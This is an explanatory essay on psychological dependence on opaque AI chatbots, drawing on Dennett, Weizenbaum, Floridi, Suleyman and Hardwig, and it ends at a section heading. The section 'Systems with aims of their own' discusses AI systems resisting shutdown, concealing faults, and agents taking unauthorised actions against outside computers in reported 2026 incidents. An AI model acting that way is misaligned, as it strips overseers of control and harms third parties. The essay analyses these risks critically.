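# Psychological dependence on AI systems people do not understand, and whether it differs from dependence on other technologies

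## What it means to depend on a system one does not understand

Psychological dependence on artificial intelligence (AI) is a state in which a person feels unable or unwilling to think, decide or cope without an AI system, whether or not they actually could. These systems are mostly chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue a piece of writing. People use chatbots to answer questions, make decisions and sometimes ease loneliness. Nobody, including the engineers who built them, can fully explain how they produce a given reply. Some writers consider dependence on such systems the main danger of AI, while others reply that people have always relied on experts, tools and institutions they could not understand.

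In an ordinary case, a 60-year-old woman gets a letter from her clinic with a blood test result. Her eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, is 58, and the clinic wants to repeat the test in three months. She types the letter into a chatbot and asks whether she should worry. She reads that the figure is slightly low, that a single reading often means little, and that she should avoid ibuprofen until the next test. So she stops taking ibuprofen for her knee and does not call the clinic. The advice happens to be sensible, but she could not have told that from the reply, and she does not know how the chatbot produced it.

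### Use, reliance, trust and dependence

When the patient asks the chatbot a question and reads its answer, she is only using it. She begins to rely on it when she acts on the answer without checking it independently, in this case by putting the ibuprofen back in the cupboard. If she had phoned a pharmacist first, she would have used the chatbot just as much but relied on it far less.

People can use a system without relying on it, even when nobody can see how it works. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) imagine a security service whose image-recognition system flags an unarmed person as a threat. An officer checks the video footage, sees no weapon and takes no action. The officer still does not know why the system went wrong, but the mistake does no harm. Wood and Rebera then imagine the same system in a weapon that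 selects and attacks targets by itself, perhaps out of radio contact, where nobody can catch the mistake before it harms someone.

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will get things right. It often accompanies reliance, but either can occur without the other. A junior lawyer with only an hour to review a contract may rely on a machine summary she does not trust, and a patient might trust a chatbot completely but still call the clinic because her daughter insists.

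Trust and reliance become problems only when they don't match how good the system is. Calibrated reliance means relying on a system more where it is more often right. Over-reliance means accepting its output when the output is wrong and one could have done better. The patient, for example, would have over-relied on the reply if it had told her to double her dose when the leaflet in the packet said otherwise. Calibration is hard without some sign of where the system is weak. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained in an interview that AI tools do not rate their own confidence accurately, whereas human colleagues tend to say when they are guessing. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) discusses the interview and adds that even an accurate confidence rating would leave room for error, and that readers often cannot spot the errors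 at a glance.

The patient also now believes that one low reading often means little, based on evidence she cannot assess. Philosophers, following John Hardwig, call this epistemic dependence. She was already in that position before she opened the chatbot, because the clinic's figure of 58 comes from a formula she has never seen.

Psychological dependence goes beyond reliance and concerns what a person feels able to do without the system. Suppose that over the next year she takes every medical letter to the chatbot, then every decision about food and exercise, and one weekend the service goes down. If she reads the leaflet instead and is untroubled, she has relied on the chatbot heavily but is not dependent on it in this sense. If she finds she cannot decide whether to take a painkiller, after forty years of making such decisions herself, she is dependent. Hours of use are therefore a poor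 guide to it. Dependence also differs from deskilling, which is the loss of an ability, or the failure to develop one, because a system exercises it instead. Deskilling can happen gradually to someone who feels perfectly self-sufficient, and someone can feel helpless with every skill intact.

Nor does dependence amount to addiction. Addiction is a clinical term for a disorder in which a person loses control over a habit and keeps it up in spite of serious harm, and clinicians diagnose it against set criteria. The patient may consult the chatbot twice a month, crave nothing and come to no harm, and still feel unable to decide without it. A man who talks to a chatbot until four every morning, and cannot stop although it has cost him his job, comes much closer to the clinical picture, even if he makes all his own decisions. (Medicine also speaks of "dependence" when the body has adapted to a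 drug. That meaning plays no part here.)

Researchers who measure dependence on LLMs divide it by what people want from the system. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues, 2026) describes instrumental dependency as excessive reliance on LLMs for completing tasks, solving problems and making decisions, and relational dependency as a tendency to look to them for emotional support, social bonds and friendship. The kidney patient's dependence, if she has one, is instrumental. It would become relational as well if she started writing to the chatbot in the evenings for company. The word "excessive" in the first definition assumes that the dependence is bad. It is better to define instrumental dependence as dependence on a system for getting tasks and decisions done, and relational dependence as dependence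 on it for company, comfort or approval, and then to investigate whether a given case is harmful.

### Opaque to whom?

The chatbot is opaque to the patient because she cannot follow the steps by which it got from her letter to its advice. Opacity always depends on who is trying to follow the reasoning. A kidney specialist's colleague may easily follow reasoning that is opaque to the patient.

The standard definition of epistemic opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's paper on computer simulations in science, *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, every "epistemically relevant" element of it. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know all those elements. Learning more can remove the weaker kind of opacity, but not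 essential opacity unless X's nature changes.

Which elements count as relevant matters a good deal, and Humphreys says this depends on the kind of process and, in part, on the person. One mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of what justifies the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to state. Humphreys also notes that philosophers have long disputed whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and output to know that the display shows something real. The patient, similarly, may need to know the chatbot's arithmetic, or it may be enough for her to know which medical guideline the advice agrees with, in which case much of the opacity may not matter to her.

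A system can be opaque at several levels. At the mildest, users lack the training to examine a system that others could examine, which a course in statistics and programming might fix. A system can also be opaque in practice, even to experts. Wood and Rebera point out that a person competent to understand a model may still be unable to because it has too many parts and connections to go through, and because developers retrain some systems every few weeks or months, so a new version can replace the old one before anyone has finished reviewing it. Finally, Wood and Rebera call a system opaque in principle when no human, user or developer, is in a position to understand it. Among their reasons is that the mathematics or natural laws governing a system may not be known yet. Since a discovery could change that, their category is looser than Humphreys's essential opacity. They judge that virtually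 all systems that learn from large datasets are opaque both in practice and in principle, at least in core respects, but their claim about practice is safer than their claim about principle.

For the patient the difference hardly matters, because she has to decide this week. Schliesser's paraphrase of Humphreys takes such deadlines into account by defining a process as opaque when the person who must decide, or answer for the decision, cannot survey its steps in time. On this reading, opacity depends partly on the time and effort needed to survey those steps. A research team might spend a year reverse-engineering some part of how one reply arose, but the reply would still have been opaque to everyone when the patient had to decide. According to a later Crooked Timber post, *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), neither engineers nor end users can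 survey the steps to an LLM's output in real time.

The people who build an LLM can read every number inside it without understanding how those numbers produce its answers. An LLM is a neural network, a very long chain of additions and multiplications involving billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers do not choose the weights. They start from random ones, run the network on a piece of text to get a prediction of the next word, measure the error, and let an automatic procedure shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After a vast number of repetitions the network predicts well, but no one ever had a reason for setting any particular weight where it is. Somebody with the file could look up a weight and redo a multiplication on a calculator, and would learn, say, that 0.0137 times 2.41 is about 0.033. No label connects that result with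 kidneys or ibuprofen, and whatever the network has absorbed about kidneys is typically spread across a great many weights that also help produce recipes and sonnets. Humphreys borrows a comparison from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer tracks every molecule in a glass of water and produces a mountain of computer tape, but no one can recognise in it the things they care about, such as turbulence or temperature.

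Most accounts attribute opacity to a person's lack of skill or time, or to the limits of the human brain. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity does not come from the person's limits at all. Even if he is right, the definition can stay the same. When the cause lies in the machine, there is still a person who cannot follow the steps, and questions about dependence concern that person.

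### Why people seldom notice

People often don't realize that they don't understand a device, so they may not know to take care with it. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, treats understanding as an ability. Someone who understands a machine can get it to do things, predict what it will do in new conditions, or explain what would have happened if some part had been different. The more of this she can do, the better she understands it. The feeling of having understood is separate from this ability. It serves as a signal to stop looking for more information, which is useful because completely understanding almost anything would take far too long, but the feeling can be wrong.

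The classic evidence comes from *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, published in 2002 by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, two psychologists at Yale University. *Understanding, fast and shallow* and Ylikoski both describe the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, including a zip and a can opener. For each of four items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how it works, then rated again how well they had understood it at the outset. Next they were asked a diagnostic question that someone who understood the mechanism should be able to answer, and gave another rating. Finally, they read a short expert explanation and rated their original understanding once more.

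Ylikoski reports that, across several studies, ratings dropped strongly each time participants re-rated their understanding, and many were shocked at how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this effect the illusion of explanatory depth. It goes beyond ordinary overconfidence, because people misjudge some kinds of knowledge much more than others. According to the summary in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (how to cook pasta). People generally realise, for example, when they can't name the capital of Mongolia.

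Later work also found the effect in second- and fourth-grade schoolchildren (Mills and Keil, 2004, *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*) and, for devices, in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024, *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*). It is less certain what the fall in ratings measures. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reports that trying to explain one thing also lowers people's ratings of unrelated things they have not tried to explain. So a participant who fails to explain the zip gave her first ratings too readily, but she may be losing confidence generally, or fairly concluding that she is worse at explaining than she supposed, rather than discovering a specific gap in her knowledge of zips.

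Ylikoski lists Keil's explanations for why people overestimate their understanding, and most of them apply readily to chatbots. One is that people who know what a part is for think they also know how it works. "It predicts the next word" is a description of this kind. It is true and gives a small feeling of insight, but it doesn't help explain why a chatbot gave a patient particular advice about ibuprofen. People also rarely have to explain anything, so they seldom discover that they can't, and they have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would look like. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that people may mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how it works. English may add to the confusion, since someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker asks "How does this work?" to find out which button to press. Anyone who can write a message can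 operate a chatbot, so if this suggestion is right, ease of use alone could make people think they understand it.

None of these experiments tested people's ideas about LLMs, and the illusion might be weaker there because newspapers have told the public that nobody understands LLMs. The patient may also overestimate how well she understands her kidneys after reading a clear paragraph on how they work. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that illusions of deep understanding will grow as answers become easier to get, because people tend to believe they know what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. If this is right, people who use a chatbot may fail to notice how little they understand the subject, as well as how little they understand the chatbot.

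This research generally finds that lay understanding is coarse and full of gaps, as Keil (2010) puts it in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, and that scientists may not be so different. People usually do not understand what they depend on, and this was true before AI.

### How many people, and two questions

Many people are already in the patient's position. In Türkiye, according to national statistics for 2025 that Coşkun Aslan and colleagues cite, 19.2% of people aged 16 to 74 said they used AI. The share was 39.4% among those aged 16 to 24, 30.0% among those aged 25 to 34, and 36.1% among people with higher education. Most of this use was personal, such as looking for information or entertainment, though 33.8% of it was for work and 31.4% for formal study. Among enterprises, 7.5% used at least one AI technology in 2025, up from 2.7% in 2021. These figures cover only one country and may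 soon be out of date. They also measure only use, not how many of these people rely on what they read or would feel lost without AI.

People disagree about two things here. The first is whether dependence is the main danger from AI. The other leading candidate is machine humanity, the real or apparent possession by machines of human traits such as consciousness, feelings or purposes of their own. The kidney patient could lose the habit of judging for herself even if the program she relied on had none of these traits and didn't appear to.

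The other is whether the dependence is new. Schliesser stresses that opacity is old. Human minds are often opaque to one another in Humphreys's sense, and a government that rules a whole people through officials cannot survey what the officials do. In 2008 Humphreys argued about this with the philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who held that simulations raised few if any new philosophical problems. He replied that when scientists divide a large task among themselves, no one person understands the whole, but that computation is opaque for a very different reason, because its processes are too fast and complex for any group of humans to reproduce or understand in practice.

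Whether dependence on AI is new in kind is a separate question from how much harm it does. It could be new and do little harm, or be as old in kind as dependence on medicine and still do more damage than anything else about the technology, because so many people rely on so few systems. Much depends on three factual questions: whether a record of tested reliability can stand in for understanding, whether AI weakens people's own abilities more than earlier tools did, and whether people grow attached to it in ways they never did to a calculator or a map.

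## The view that dependence, not humanlike machines, is the main danger

The philosopher Daniel Dennett considered dependence on machines a greater danger than humanlike machines. He made this argument in *The Singularity*, a short essay that Edge.org published in January 2015 among nearly 200 replies to the question "What Do You Think About Machines That Think?" According to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015), the prompt mentioned the fear that "superintelligence", machine intelligence far beyond that of humans, might threaten humanity's existence. Dennett compared that fear to an urban legend. He thought it distracted people from a nearer disaster, in which they hand control of their affairs to machines that cannot think.

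### Dennett's argument

Dennett did not set the argument out formally, but it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Each step of delegation is sensible taken alone, because the machine does that task better or faster than a person would.
2. People credit machines with more understanding than the machines have, so they ask too much of them and trust results they should doubt.
3. People lose skills they stop using, which leaves them less able to check a machine or manage without it.
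4. Nobody decides on the whole series of steps. People only ever decide on the next one.
5. Therefore authority passes to machines beyond their competence without anyone having decided that it should.

Dennett's first examples of sensible steps towards dependence are minor. Only a fool would do long sums on paper when a calculator is at hand, and few people need to memorise train timetables or read a map while driving. But he also thinks that if a diagnostic system is provably more reliable than any human diagnostician, doctors have a moral duty to use it, and a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. So even a doctor who wants to keep exercising her own judgement has strong reasons to defer to the system.

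Steps that each seem sensible can lead to a bad result in two ways, which Dennett does not separate. First, some steps only seem sensible. A driver whose satnav has chosen good routes for three years may assume that it also accounts for the weather, and follow it onto a flooded road. Second, each step may really be sensible but make the next one riskier. A hospital loses little when one doctor relies on a diagnostic system, as long as her colleagues still diagnose unaided. Once the last of those colleagues retires, nobody there can tell when the system is wrong. Better technology can prevent the driver's mistake, but it would probably speed up the hospital's loss of doctors who can diagnose unaided.

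Dennett sees nothing wrong with handing over the drudgery of thought, as long as people do not delude themselves about the machine and somehow keep their own skills from wasting away. A pharmacist who checks drug interactions by computer could meet both conditions if she knows which drugs the database leaves out and works through a case by hand now and then. Dennett doubts that most people will manage this. He thinks the limits of such useful assistants are very hard to keep in mind, and that people already depend so heavily on the internet that a crash could destroy society within days. He gives no evidence for that estimate, and his only support for the claim that skills decay is the proverb "use it or lose it".

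### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

Dennett cites a program called ELIZA as an example of people overestimating machines. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote it in the 1960s so that people could converse with a computer by typewriter.

Weizenbaum (1966) explained how ELIZA worked. The program scans a typed sentence from left to right for keywords, each of which has templates for taking the sentence apart and reusing the pieces in a reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it finds "you" and "me", takes whatever stands between them, and prints "What makes you think I hate you?" It would handle any other verb in place of "hate" the same way. If it finds no keyword, it prints a remark without content or returns to something the user typed earlier. Its best-known version, DOCTOR, parodied a psychotherapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who encourages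 patients to do most of the talking. As *The Limits of Computation* recounts, Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can pose as someone who knows almost nothing about the real world.

Users took ELIZA far more seriously than Weizenbaum expected. Smithsonian magazine quotes his remark that some were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. His secretary wanted a few minutes with the program and soon asked him to leave the room. The University of St Andrews lecture *Joseph Weizenbaum* adds that therapists proposed automated therapy and that people believed ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. Weizenbaum concluded that even brief contact with a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Writers on computing now call the tendency to read understanding into a computer's words the ELIZA effect.

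These are anecdotes about people who had never met anything like ELIZA, so they show that the effect can occur but not how common or lasting it is. They also concern a program that anyone could have understood, and Weizenbaum published its rules to show readers how simple it was. In a 1962 article, which *The Limits of Computation* also describes, he had quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's view that behaviour looks intelligent to an observer who cannot see how it comes about. If Minsky was right, people overestimate machines because they cannot see how they work. A few pages of explanation could correct that mistake about ELIZA, but nobody can write a comparable explanation of a large language model.

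*On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) makes an argument about dependence that draws little on ELIZA. Its examples include the programs that selected targets in the Vietnam War and ran the Pentagon's war games. Teams of programmers patched such systems together over many years, and most of the original programmers had moved on by the time officials began to use them, so no person or small team still understood how they worked. As a result, Weizenbaum argued, officials made decisions by rules that nobody could state, and nobody dared to change the rules because almost any alteration might stop the system working. Some large computers already ran on operating systems that no one liked but no one could replace, because too many people depended on them.

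He thought responsibility disappeared too. His father used to settle arguments by declaring "it is written", but the son could at least read the text, imagine its human author and disagree. The Pentagon's systems had no such author. Officials believed they were making policy, but they were accepting the output of a technology they did not understand, and no human was responsible for it.

Weizenbaum granted that a program called Dendral already commanded more chemistry than many chemists with doctorates, and that another, Mathlab, did the same in applied mathematics. These programs did not trouble him because they rested on explicit theories. Someone who rejects a result from Mathlab can identify the mathematics they disagree with.

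In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum allows that computers may reach correct decisions in some judicial and psychiatric cases, but always on grounds that "no human being should be willing to accept", a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*. The University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn’t do* links his objection to the incomprehensibility of large programs. It adds the later example of the chess computer Deep Blue, since one may know how it works without knowing why it made a particular move against Garry Kasparov. Another passage from the book, reprinted in Rough Type's *Eliza’s world*, describes how dependence becomes permanent. Weizenbaum thought American government and business could have managed without computers after the war, but built them so deeply into their operations that removing them would have wrecked those operations. His student Rosenberg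 wrote in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980) that this left users either to redo the computer's work themselves or to accept its output uncritically.

Developers now often retrain some AI systems without understanding the result, which contradicts Weizenbaum's prediction that systems nobody understands would become impossible to change. Users face almost the opposite problem from the one he foresaw, because the system they rely on may change without their asking for it or noticing.

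### Floridi's version

The philosopher Luciano Floridi shares Dennett's impatience with talk of machine takeover. In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022), he argues that AI has separated agency, meaning success at tasks, from intelligence. He thinks machines now succeed at more and more tasks while remaining no cleverer than a toaster. They succeed partly because people have adapted the world to them with sensors, data and devices. A warehouse robot, for instance, works well if someone has put a barcode on every shelf. This adds to the argument about lost skills, because a firm that wanted to go back to human workers would have to rebuild the warehouse as well as retrain the staff.

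In an earlier article, Floridi (2017) listed delegating sensitive tasks to such "stupid" agents as one of the risks ahead, which is close to Dennett's conclusion. But dependence is not his main worry. In his 2022 article, he warns that people may misuse, overuse or underuse the technology, and he calls climate change the greatest threat to humanity. He agrees with Dennett mainly in dismissing the danger of humanlike machines.

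Floridi's claim that machines lack intelligence keeps getting harder to defend. He once promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal by July 2018 in a yearly version of the Turing test, which asks whether a judge can tell a machine from a human by its written answers. In 2022 he saw no sign of a real winner, but in August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI wrote that machines had passed the test and hardly anyone had noticed. Floridi can reply that passing was never sufficient for intelligence, and his *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* does hold that large language models "do not think, reason or understand". That may be true, but it becomes less useful for deciding when to rely on such machines as they become able to do more.

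### When the machine knows more than its user

Dennett wrote that the real danger was "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". In 2026, AI systems solve problems in research mathematics. One can still call them clueless if the word means that they are not conscious, but a mathematician who gives such a system the kind of problem it reliably solves is not giving it authority beyond its competence.

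This strengthens the premise that each step is sensible. Dennett's point about the malpractice suit applies to any profession in which a machine outperforms the people, and refusing to use the machine becomes harder to justify as it improves.

His premise about overestimation needs rewording. ELIZA understood nothing, so users who credited it with any understanding overestimated it, but people can either overestimate or underestimate current systems. If understanding is an ability, as Ylikoski holds, a system that solves new problems and works out what would follow from different assumptions has at least some understanding. Users still need to know where such a system fails, and greater competence can make its errors harder to spot. The kidney patient from the opening example could have recognised absurd advice from a chatbot, but whether or not she overestimates its understanding, she has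 no way of catching a subtle error in advice that is usually better than her own judgement.

This report later discusses experiments on whether people lose skills by leaving them to AI. If they do, the loss matters less on an ordinary day, when the machine is better than they ever were, than when the machine fails or is unavailable. By then, fewer people will have seen any reason to stay in practice.

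Progress in AI has the least effect on the premise that nobody decides on the whole series of steps, though people make many of the individual decisions openly. For example, a hospital board holds a recorded vote on whether to buy a system, but no board votes on whether doctors should become unable to practise without one.

So the premises mostly survive, but they no longer lead to Dennett's conclusion, which depended on machines being worse than people thought. A version that does without incompetence would run as follows:

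1. People have good reason to hand over each task that a system does better than they do.
2. The further a system surpasses its users at a task, the less they can judge its output or notice when it goes wrong.
3. Handing tasks over weakens people's ability to do them, and people rearrange their institutions around the system.
4. Nobody decides on the sum of these changes.
5. Therefore people lose the power to judge, correct or take back decisions made on their behalf, without having chosen to lose it and however good the decisions are.

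Suppose a water company has an AI system schedule its pumps. The system does better than the engineers from the first month, and the company saves a tenth of its electricity. Fifteen years later those engineers have retired, nobody has trained successors, and the control room has no manual controls. Then the pressure in the oldest district slowly starts to rise. The system may be raising it because this reduces leaks across the network, or a recent update may have introduced a fault. The staff cannot tell which, and they cannot run the network themselves while they investigate.

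Even while the system is right, the company has lost something worth having, because it cannot count on the system always being right or always being available. The supplier might go bankrupt or raise its price tenfold. Some of the decisions left to the system are also not technical. Whether to save electricity when doing so harms the oldest pipes and the people who live above them is a choice about who is made worse off, and skill at running pumps doesn't entitle anyone to make it. Weizenbaum objected to computer judges for this kind of reason, so the revised argument is closer to his than to Dennett's.

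The revision weakens the conclusion. Dennett predicted bad decisions, but under the revised argument people are only exposed if decisions turn bad. How much that exposure matters depends on how the systems behave, so it is harder to rank dependence as the main danger without considering what they might do.

### Systems with aims of their own

Many AI researchers think the greater danger is a capable system that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Floridi quotes an early version of this concern from the mathematician Irving John Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

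The modern argument starts from how developers train AI systems, which is by rewarding behaviour. Many different aims can lead to the same behaviour in training, and nobody can read an aim off a model's weights, so developers may not find out which aim they have produced until circumstances change. Almost any aim is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and gains access to money and computers. A capable system might therefore try to avoid being switched off without having any feelings about it, much as a chess program protects its queen. The danger differs most from dependence on an ordinary machine when something goes wrong. A fault in a pump does not stop engineers from repairing it, but an AI system with unwanted aims might conceal the problem, and a more competent system would conceal it better.

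In 2015 Dennett could treat superintelligence as a remote prospect. In a later restatement quoted by Philosophy Break, he accepted that it was possible in principle, but said that building it would be orders of magnitude harder than its cheerleaders claimed and that the dangers of misplaced authority were much more likely. Floridi was more dismissive. He compared the prospect to Bertrand Russell's china teapot in orbit around the sun, which nobody can disprove and nobody should take seriously. In 2026, however, AI laboratories disclosed that agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves, had taken unauthorised actions against computers belonging to outside organisations. Floridi's comparison is weaker now because these incidents resemble the beginning of the danger, while there is still no evidence of a teapot.

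The incidents are weaker evidence of lasting aims, because an agent that breaks into a computer may still be pursuing the task people gave it, by means they would have forbidden. But the incidents do show that a system can be competent, wayward and hard to supervise at the same time, which Dennett's picture of clueless machines did not allow for.

Part of the disagreement is over what "main danger" means. Dennett ranked dangers by how soon and how likely they were, and stressed that dependence required no further breakthroughs. People who worry about machines' aims usually rank dangers by how bad the worst outcome would be and whether people could recover from it. Dependence could easily come first on Dennett's ranking and machines' aims first on theirs. But Dennett's ranking also relied on his belief that capable artificial agents were a long way off, which is no longer a safe assumption.

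### Counterfeit people

Others see the danger in how human the machines appear. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, Suleyman (2025) describes a system that shows every outward sign of consciousness but, he supposes, is not conscious. It would talk fluently and warmly, remember past conversations, claim to have experiences, and set its own goals. He expected developers could build one within two or three years with existing technology, and that before long anyone with a laptop could too.

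Suleyman worries most that many people will believe so strongly in the illusion of conscious AI that they campaign for AI rights and even AI citizenship. They will say that their AI suffers and has a right not to be switched off. They will be hard to prove wrong, because nobody can observe another being's consciousness directly, and one recent survey lists 22 theories of what consciousness is. Suleyman expects this to cause bitter political division, and he expects some people to lose touch with reality altogether. He wants companies to stop encouraging the idea that their products are conscious, and to design in moments that break the illusion.

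He has a stake in this, since in the same essay he says he wants to build the most supportive AI companion imaginable. His proposal would keep the memory and the warm personality but remove the claims to an inner life. Users may not notice the difference. In an IBM article about his proposal, a researcher named Rossi says that developers may add language, memory and empathy one at a time because each is useful, and that together these produce a seemingly conscious AI.

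Dennett himself came to see machines that seem human as a great danger. His essay "The Problem with Counterfeit People" appeared in *The Atlantic* in 2023, when chatbots had become fluent enough to pass for humans in many online settings. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him calling counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and demanding that governments outlaw making them. Wadler (2023) reproduces a passage in which Dennett explains that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed. He argues that fake people who distract and frighten the public let powerful companies and governments control its attention, until citizens accept their own subjugation.

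Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called Dennett's essay alarmist and noted how scathing it was about the leading AI companies. In *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people*, noeticengines found it inconsistent with Dennett's years of arguing against philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like conscious humans but lack consciousness. The critic asks how a machine that passes for a person can be a counterfeit if nothing could separate a zombie from a person. Dennett has a fairly good answer, which is that a forged banknote may match a real one to the last fibre and still be a forgery because of where it came from. A chatbot in a text window also matches a human in far fewer respects than a zombie would.

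The essay is less consistent with what Dennett wrote in 2015. Then, he saw the danger in machines that people overestimated, a danger nobody had planned. In 2023 he described machines that deceive people on behalf of someone who profits. Both arguments rely on people's readiness to see a mind where there may be none, but the remedies differ. A law against impersonation would help prevent the fraud, but it wouldn't help a doctor who can no longer diagnose without a computer.

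### Whether the dangers can be kept apart

People can become dependent on a machine because it seems human. Suleyman suggests that people will trust a chatbot with a reliable memory and may start to seek its approval. The IBM article notes that humanlike interaction tends to keep people coming back, which gives companies that measure success by engagement a reason to provide it. Human likeness seems most likely to cause relational dependence. Instrumental dependence often does not require it. Drivers rely on satnavs, and officials relied on the Pentagon's war games, without taking either for a person.

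Dependence can make a misbehaving system harder to stop. The water company cannot switch off its scheduling system just because it suspects something is wrong, since the taps would run dry. Weizenbaum's officials faced the same difficulty with programs that had no aims of their own. The difficulty is greater if staff can no longer recognise misbehaviour, and greater still if part of the public believes that switching the system off would be killing someone. Anyone who relies on the off switch to protect against machines with their own aims therefore has reason to worry about dependence too.

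Even so, the dangers are distinct. If people stopped depending on AI, an agent could still break into a computer whose owner had never used AI. If every system did exactly what its makers intended, the water company would still have lost its engineers. If chatbots wrote in impersonal prose, doctors would still rely on accurate ones. The claim that dependence matters more than humanlike machines is most convincing for everyday harm to ordinary users, which requires neither unintended aims nor a humanlike personality. For the worst outcomes, dependence seems mainly to make other failures harder to recover from, and neither Dennett nor Weizenbaum shows that it would be the main cause.

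The argument about dependence does not settle whether a machine could be conscious, or what people would owe it if it were. Dennett wrote that it was beside the point whether IBM's Watson, his example of a diagnostic system, could think. Suleyman sees no evidence of consciousness in today's systems and calls research on "model welfare", the moral claims that AI systems might have, premature and dangerous. He calls it dangerous because it may make people more deluded or more dependent, but a belief can have those effects and still be true. The academics he criticises think that people owe moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and someone who accepts every premise about dependence still has to estimate that chance separately.

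## The view that dependence on AI is of a familiar kind

People who see nothing new in dependence on AI base their case on the fact that people already rely on advice they cannot check. The kidney patient, for example, could not have checked a doctor's advice about ibuprofen any more than she could check the chatbot's. Most of what anyone believes about medicine, engineering or the economy comes from other people, and hardly anyone could work through the reasons for it. If it is sensible to believe a doctor on these terms, they argue, then relying on a source one does not understand cannot be a mistake in itself, and what matters is how good the source is and how anyone can tell.

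### Why it can be rational to believe what one cannot check

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins with things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat is premature ventricular contraction. He can imagine how he would get the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but he could never get it for all of them, because there is too much of it and life is too short.

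He then imagines an expert, A, who has evidence for a claim, and a layman, B, who has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe the claim. Hardwig argues that this is enough to make B's belief rational. B could be the kidney patient, and A a kidney specialist who tells her that a single low reading often means little. Her reasons for believing this are about the specialist, not kidneys. She knows that he trained for years, that a hospital employs him, and that her own doctor sends patients to him.

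In Hardwig's view, a layman's reasons for believing that an expert has evidence are not themselves evidence for the expert's claim. When a patient learns that a specialist has evidence for ignoring one low reading, the medical case for ignoring it gets no stronger. So a chain of people vouching for one another supports a claim only if the person at the end has the evidence. Some philosophers object that an expert's word is itself a kind of evidence. Hardwig replies that most of his argument stands as long as the layman's reasons depend on the expert's.

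B has not done the research and may never be able to. He may be unable to judge the expert's evidence, or even to understand it. Hardwig thinks B's belief can still be rational, because denying this leads to an absurd result. If unverified beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew, since each person could verify a smaller share of it.

Hardwig goes further and says that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because someone who insisted on checking everything would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A patient can ask other doctors about a cardiologist, but then she is relying on more experts. She can raise an objection, but only someone with the right training can judge whether it is good. Hardwig says that a patient who gets conflicting medical opinions should not read up on the problem and make her own diagnosis. He allows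 one important exception: a layman may refuse to defer if he has reason to think that the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. Other experts can worry less about motives, because they can test the argument.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig gives the example of a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which measured how often a beam of light produced particles with a property called charm. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 years of labour, and some 50 physicists then put in perhaps another 50 years of labour collecting data. Five groups in different places analysed more than two million pictures. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimenters, so none of them could have revised the theory if the results required it. Most theorists could not have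 run the experiment, and neither the experimenters nor the theorists could have built the equipment.

Hardwig leaves open whether a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or whether only the whole community of physicists knows the result, so that each physicist may say "we know" but not "I know". Either way, even leading scientists rely on work they cannot check, so such reliance is not just a failing of the uneducated.

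If a chatbot replaces the expert, A, much of the argument still works. The patient needs good reasons to believe that the chatbot is a good source on kidneys, but she doesn't need to follow its calculations, just as she doesn't need to follow the specialist's thoughts. But Hardwig's expert has inquired long and systematically, and it is doubtful whether a chatbot has inquired into kidneys at all. One way to repair the argument is to treat the chatbot as a link in a chain that still ends with human experts.

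### Markets, states and language models

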